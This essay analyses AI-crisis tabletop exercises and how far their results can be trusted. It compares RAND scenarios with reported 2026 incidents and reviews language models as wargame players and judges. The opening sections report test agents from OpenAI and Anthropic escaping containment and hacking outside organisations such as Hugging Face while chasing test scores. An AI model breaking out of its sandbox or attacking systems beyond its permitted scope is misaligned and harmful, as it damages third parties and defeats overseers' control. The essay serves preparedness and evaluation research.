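| Who held the evidence | Mostly private companies | The two companies | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Who could stop the agents | Unclear | OpenAI | Anthropic |

RAND's exercise allowed a week for attribution, which was about right for the Hugging Face attack, though there OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source by comparing files rather than through an intelligence briefing. They did so quickly because OpenAI had kept the evidence and was willing to contact Hugging Face. From 16 to 21 July, the public knew about the attack but not that OpenAI's models had carried it out. If the victim had been a power company during a crisis over Taiwan, five days might have been enough for officials to blame China, the mistake that RAND's players feared.

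The players, and the people who drew on their exercise to discuss doctrine, worried about agents that spread faster than a committee could meet. Anthropic's test runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and OpenAI's agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems. A person who was watching and knew what to look for could have intervened. The delay was in noticing the activity, so a faster procedure for ordering a shutdown would have saved little time.

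Players in both American and European exercises correctly expected to depend on private companies for evidence, but they seem to have given less thought to how that evidence might change. The developer's first explanation in Anthropic's case was honest but misleading, so officials who rehearse with a company representative should sometimes have that person return in the second turn with a different diagnosis.

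RAND's players wanted to know a rogue AI's goals before they tried to communicate with it. In the real cases, the models were trying to get a better score. OpenAI attributes its agents' actions to their attempts to solve the test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. Negotiation would have been pointless, but a clearer instruction about which systems were off limits might have helped.

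No government had to force a shutdown, because the companies stopped their own tests. Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also requires the consequences to be potentially catastrophic. The incidents come close to that standard, but the companies regained control once they knew they had lost it.

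The harder question of what officials could do if an owner refused therefore remains untested. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines one option, cutting the electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both swiftly and lawfully. The realistic route is through the courts. Officials might also struggle to find the right building, and its backup power could keep the AI running, as backup power did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. The paper argues that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. RAND's players had begun to consider how to carry it out when they asked which machines they could reach.

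The incidents also raised the problem of when to restart a system, in a more serious form than CISA's 2024 exercise had. OpenAI repaired the damage it had found and restarted, but lost control again within a day. The repairs dealt with the software around the models, while the models' behaviour was part of the cause.

Much of what players rehearsed did not happen. Nobody died, no power station failed, and officials did not have to mobilise against China or tell the public to unplug its robots. This is not a reason to stop rehearsing those events, because the models were pursuing narrow tasks and their developers wanted to stop them. Similar incidents are likely enough to be worth planning for. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though a recreation may not reliably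 predict real-world behaviour.

Other features of the incidents appear in none of the main published scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology's scenario came closest, because it started with a laboratory that might have lost control of an AI, but the officials in it had intelligence to work from. In Anthropic's case, a victim first learned of the attack from a message sent by the company whose model had attacked it. A small firm that gets such a message has to decide whether it is genuine, what the model took and whether to believe the sender's account, with no records of its own to check against. The danger also came from safety testing, so a government that banned such tests in response would learn less about the next model.

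Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model running on its own computers to counter the breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). RAND's players had expected defenders to need AI, and the European players had treated a freely downloadable model as useful to criminals. Neither group had to consider a victim of American AI that defended itself with a Chinese model, or how a rule against using such models would have hindered that defence.

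## How far the results of an exercise can be trusted

The incidents of 2026 matched some of what RAND's players had expected but not the rest. How much an exercise's accuracy matters depends on what the exercise was for. Organisers use exercises to discover problems, train people and predict behaviour, and a result good enough for one purpose can be worthless for another.

### Discovery, training and prediction

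Using an exercise to discover problems requires the least evidence, because the findings can be checked separately. If a player asks who can order a robot manufacturer to stop its machines and nobody at the table knows, the organisers can look for the answer afterwards. If no official has that power, the gap is real, however unrepresentative the players were. Only one of the four groups that played the Robot Insurgency pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised telecommunications too. Engineers can check that against the networks themselves, and its truth doesn't depend on how many groups raised it.

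An exercise works as training if participants later perform better than they would have without it. Testing this requires comparing them with similar people who didn't take part, preferably months later and without warning. Participants' own ratings are much easier to collect, but participants may rate an exercise highly because they enjoyed it, even if they learned nothing.

Prediction is the most demanding use of an exercise. To claim that a cabinet would retaliate against China, an analyst needs players who resemble that cabinet, enough runs to distinguish a pattern from chance, and preferably some real decisions to compare with the simulated ones. Even then, players may choose differently from real leaders because their mistakes don't lose them soldiers or elections.

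Exercises can support a more modest kind of prediction, about whether changing one thing changes what players do. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023, which CSIS designed as a randomised controlled trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Random assignment makes such a comparison fair even when the players aren't typical of real decision-makers, though a small trial can still miss a real effect. RAND's four runs don't allow this inference, because RAND adjusted the scenario between them and the groups differed in many other ways.

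### The arithmetic of a few runs

Players in all four runs of the Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down infected machines. If a share *p* of similar groups would want this, and the groups are independent, the chance that all four want it is *p*⁴. For *p* = 0.4 that is only 2.6%, so four out of four would be surprising.

By convention, statisticians often rule out a share if it would give the observed result a probability below 5%. If *p* is the share of similar groups that would raise an issue, the probability that all four runs raise it is *p*⁴. Solving *p*⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%, which is the one-sided 95% lower bound. A unanimous result from four runs is therefore compatible with an issue that slightly fewer than half of similar groups would raise. With ten out of ten, the bound is 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%.

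| Runs in which the issue arose | Share of similar groups that would raise it |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | At least 47% |
| 2 of 4 | At least 10% |
| 1 of 4 | At least 1% |
| 0 of 4 | At most 53% |
| 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 of 29 | At least 90% |

The row for an issue that never arose is easy to overlook. The Robot Insurgency records no discussion of who may order a shutdown if an owner refuses, but half of similar groups might still discuss it.

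These figures are too generous, because they assume that the organisers picked the groups at random from the population of interest and that the groups had nothing else in common. RAND invited its players, most of them analysts, and every group heard much the same briefing and considered much the same options. In the extreme case, the briefing alone would make any group ask for a shutdown. The four runs would then count as a single observation, and the bound would fall to 5%. Nobody knows where between 5% and 47% the right figure lies. More runs would reduce the effect of chance differences between groups, but a cabinet might still decide differently from analysts, however many groups of analysts took part.

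Another problem is that notetakers usually decide what counts as an issue after hearing the discussion. Suppose 30 topics could come up, and each has an even chance of coming up in any run. The chance that a given topic comes up in all four runs is 0.5⁴, about 6%, so on average about two of the 30 will come up in every run by chance. Organisers can reduce this problem by writing down beforehand which issues they intend to count.

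### How the organisers shape the result

RAND's players can suggest courses of action that aren't on their list, but in a two-hour meeting they tend to work from the briefing document they are given. If it mentions a shutdown, their interest in shutdowns comes partly from the person who wrote it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games strongly bias players towards action. Players who have set aside an afternoon to manage a crisis are unlikely to recommend waiting for more information, though a real committee might do that.

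The opening story affects the results just as much. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes a game that begins with China committed to war and American forces out of position. China then always wins, and the organisers learn little from the players' choices beyond the effect of the starting position they set. Organisers could check for such effects by giving some groups a different opening, or no list of options.

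A facilitator can also steer a discussion without meaning to. The chair of RAND's meeting has some control over which topics get time. A chair who asks "Should we cut the power?" is asking a reasonable question, but also introducing a new option. Recording who first raised each topic would separate the players' ideas from the facilitator's.

If the second turn reveals the culprit before players reassess their first advice, as in the Robot Insurgency, hindsight can also distort the reassessment. People tend to remember having been less wrong than they were, so players should write down their first advice before the second turn begins. Organisers could prepare two versions of the second turn, one in which the agents were responsible and one in which China was, and toss a coin to choose between them. This would test the first advice more fairly, because it would have to make sense in both.

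Fixed turns are also common outside RAND. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) notes that outcomes are generally predetermined in decision games, where players mainly discuss their choices. Fixing the outcomes keeps groups comparable, but it doesn't show what the players' choices would have led to.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over control of an exercise concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command ran that July and August. It involved about 13,500 people, cost around $250 million and combined live forces with computer simulation. An American Blue force fought a Red force defending a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. The command was testing new concepts for fighting such a war, and its leaders had said beforehand that Red was free to win.

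Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue couldn't intercept them. He expected an American attack, so he struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded the loss of well over a dozen American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers put the ships back and continued. They then restricted what Red could do, including by making it expose air defences that Blue could destroy and keeping it from attacking aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper stopped commanding Red partway through and complained that the exercise had become scripted, and Blue went on to win.

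The organisers had a serious defence. Thousands of troops were available for live training only on fixed dates, and ending the exercise after a few days would have wasted most of that training. They also argued that the exercise's setup partly explained the result of the first attack. Peacetime shipping rules and the need to match the live forces had placed the fleet closer to shore than a wartime commander would have chosen, and the simulation had not represented the ships' defences properly. Senior officers denied that anyone had rigged the result and said the exercise was meant to test concepts through every phase of a campaign.

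This defence justifies restarting the exercise. Troops who have come to practise a landing should get to practise it, and Red's early success had already exposed a possible weakness that the Navy could study separately. But it doesn't justify treating Blue's later victory as evidence that the new concepts worked. The command's own report on the exercise eventually acknowledged that controllers had restricted Red until the outcome was scripted, so although the second half was useful training, it barely tested the concepts.

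RAND's tabletops avoid this dispute because they have no red team to restrain. Scripting the adversary is more transparent than changing the rules midway, but it gives the adversary no more freedom than Red had after the restart.

### Language models as players

Small samples would matter less if language models could stand in for players, because organisers can repeat an exercise with models hundreds of times. But it is hard to know whether the results apply to people.

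*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful early comparison of human players and language models. In the human games, 214 people with national security backgrounds worked in 48 teams to advise the US President in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second move, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, whatever the team had recommended. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each set-up.

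Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were less like people by this measure. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the actions chosen. That is a serious flaw in a substitute for human players, because organisers invite a particular general or minister on the basis that another might decide differently.

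A second study from that year, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had language models control eight fictional nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in no predictable pattern, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The 2024 study warned that only limited extrapolation from simulated wargames is possible.

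Those models are now far out of date, but tests of newer ones have not settled the matter. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same briefings and options that American students had received in four simulations. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions in the first round, and in 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17% to 33% of the time, and the models' second-round agreement was hardly better than chance.

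The players were students rather than ministers, and there were only 45 second-round decisions. It would also help to know how often two groups of students agree. But the drop weakens the case for using models in place of officials, because the second round is when players have to adapt to what has happened.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, choosing each turn from a ladder of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games, and none chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, because it became far more aggressive as time ran out. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may account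 for some of the change.

The simulation's rules also affected the results. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less violent but still extreme move, and the simulation escalated it to all-out war under a rule that replaced some moves at random to represent accidents. A reader who saw only the count would think GPT-5.2 had chosen all-out war.

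League and Dawson expected similar escalation when they put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when Red got an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals of the game rather than from the models. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu. They say they don't know which difference mattered, and propose running one model a few hundred times while varying the goals and the menu separately.

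Running a model many times doesn't by itself make the results trustworthy. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. If one model makes the same choice in all 1,000 games, the formula for unanimous runs gives a lower bound of 99.7% on how often it makes that choice, but only for that model with that prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed the models' decisions.

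Panda and Reddie conclude in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that wargames played by models provide data on models, not on human behaviour. League and Dawson accept this but think the models are worth studying in their own right, since officials will increasingly use them to help make decisions. Both positions are sound, and the game described in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) is consistent with both. NATO played against an AI Russia in the Arctic, and the organisers' stated aim was to evaluate the AI adversary itself. It is also safe to use model-run games to find ideas that people can then test. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends them for generating hypotheses but rules them out as a replacement for research on humans.

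### Language models as judges

Someone also has to judge whether a player's action succeeds. Instructors at the US Army War College have used language models to reduce this work in a student exercise on the Pacific, according to the college's journal War Room (2026). NATO's Joint Warfare Centre describes in *From Strategy to Code* how it tested models as judges, players and scenario writers. Inconsistent judging does little harm in a classroom, where the discussion matters more than the outcome, but it is a much more serious problem when officials intend to use the outcome.

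In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how inconsistent the judging was in an exercise about the Hugging Face break-in. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the judge sets a target, and the roll of a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept the die rolls the same and changed only the judge. The players were scripted so that they could not react to rulings.

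In one example, a player gives an action a 60% chance of success and the die shows 10. Under the rulebook, a 60% chance means a target of 9, and the roll gains 2 for the strength of the player's case, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. When Gemini 3.1 Pro is free to set its own target, it sets 12 and adds nothing to the roll, so the action fails.

Running the model again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it could only adjust the rulebook's target, and 14% to 16% when it set the target alone. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results. Of these, 24 changed from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the total number of successes rose by only eight. An organiser who checked the judge by its overall success rate would have seen little sign of these reversals.

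One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. Epstein's test can't show which rulings were right. Because the players followed a script, it also can't show how an early ruling would alter the rest of a game. The test is still a strong reason to publish the number of rulings behind each finding. Human judges may be just as inconsistent, but organisers can rarely check by having them judge the same game twice, because they usually remember it.

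### The demand for a safety case

In *Position*, a paper with Mark Riedl, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if outsiders can check it. Matlin names five ways these games can fail, all of which are easy to picture in an AI crisis exercise.

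| Failure | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already want to give AI agents more freedom cite a game as if it had reached that conclusion independently |
| Adjudication opacity | The judge rules that a shutdown failed, and nobody can establish why |
| Role collapse | The model playing Beijing gradually starts to reason like a cautious American adviser |
| Escalation through adjudication | The players choose restraint, but the judge describes the result as a provocation |
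| Failure of strategic imagination | The model repeats familiar moves, so the players never face a new one |

League and Dawson saw something like the last of these in their Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game.

Matlin makes this demand even though *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), published a year earlier, described language models as approaching human experts in strategic planning. Matlin is concerned that a model can determine both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result, so one hidden bias can affect the whole game. Neither ordinary benchmarks nor success in the wargame itself can rule this out. For now, Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI agents that influence decisions.

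CSIS has proposed testing bills against an AI adversary. A safety case for such a test might have to show that the bill still looks good when the organisers reword the prompt, change the judge or replace the model. It would also need a record of every ruling, which is a lot of work for one bill.

One objection to this requirement is that human exercises don't face it, even though human controllers scripted the end of Millennium Challenge. League and Dawson argue that people should judge AI players against human play, not perfection. Their argument is a better reason to demand good records from both kinds of exercise than to relax the requirement for models, because one model's bias can affect thousands of games, whereas human umpires differ in their biases.

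Demanding a safety case for a model-run game goes too far when the aim is discovery. If the game suggests that nobody at a ministry has the AI supplier's emergency number, somebody can check the phone list. The finding then no longer depends on the game, so a safety case would add nothing. Predictions are different because officials usually have no similar way to check them.

### The reply that exercises only explore

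Defenders of exercises often reply that people who criticise their accuracy misunderstand their purpose. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) describes wargames as offering insight into how people make decisions, not as predicting events or fully reproducing reality. RAND likewise presents its AI exercises as preparation. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the invented crisis never happened, because an exercise, like a fire drill, can be useful even if the event it rehearses never occurs.

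But the people who use the results often draw stronger conclusions. The US Army considered giving AI agents more autonomy after its Pacific tabletop, which makes sense only if the exercise gave some indication of how such agents would perform. CSIS said its game had demonstrated how well an agent could mimic Beijing. A website summarised RAND's exercises on an AI-generated virus as showing that containing advanced AI was probably infeasible, although the exercises could show only that the players thought so.

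A simple way to test a finding is to rewrite it with the players as its subject. "The players didn't know who could isolate a data centre" is as useful as the original finding, and officials can act on it after checking the rules. But "China would back down" becomes "The players expected China to back down", which is a much weaker claim, and the exercise provides no evidence that the players were right.

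### Whether exercises improve later performance

If exercises are mainly preparation, what matters most is whether participants respond better to a real emergency, and there is little direct evidence on this. In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises and found that the studies mostly reported gains in participants' knowledge and in how prepared they felt. Much less was known about how participants performed in later emergencies.

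The evidence is better for the debrief, or hotwash, than for other parts of an exercise. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples in a 2013 analysis and found that people who held debriefs performed about 25% better on average than those who didn't. This supports keeping time for the hotwash, though many of the samples involved tasks that people repeat, and a cabinet may face an AI crisis only once.

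Epstein describes a 2025 study in which 16 exercise experts reached consensus on 29 of 40 design features. They gave priority to clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing, and did not call realism essential. Their experience deserves weight, but agreement among people who run exercises can't establish that exercises work.

Real incidents rarely show whether an exercise helped, either. OpenAI took part in CISA's exercise in June 2024, and two years later its on-call staff let a suspicious test continue. This is weak evidence against the exercise, which concerned outside attackers and may have involved different staff. It is also impossible to know how OpenAI would have responded without the exercise.

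A randomised trial could test whether exercises improve an agency's response, at little extra cost. A government that plans to run exercises for 40 agencies over a year could draw lots to decide which 20 go first, give all 40 the same surprise drill halfway through the year, and then run the exercises for the other 20. Evaluators who didn't know which agencies had already practised would time how long each took to find the person authorised to shut down a failing AI system.
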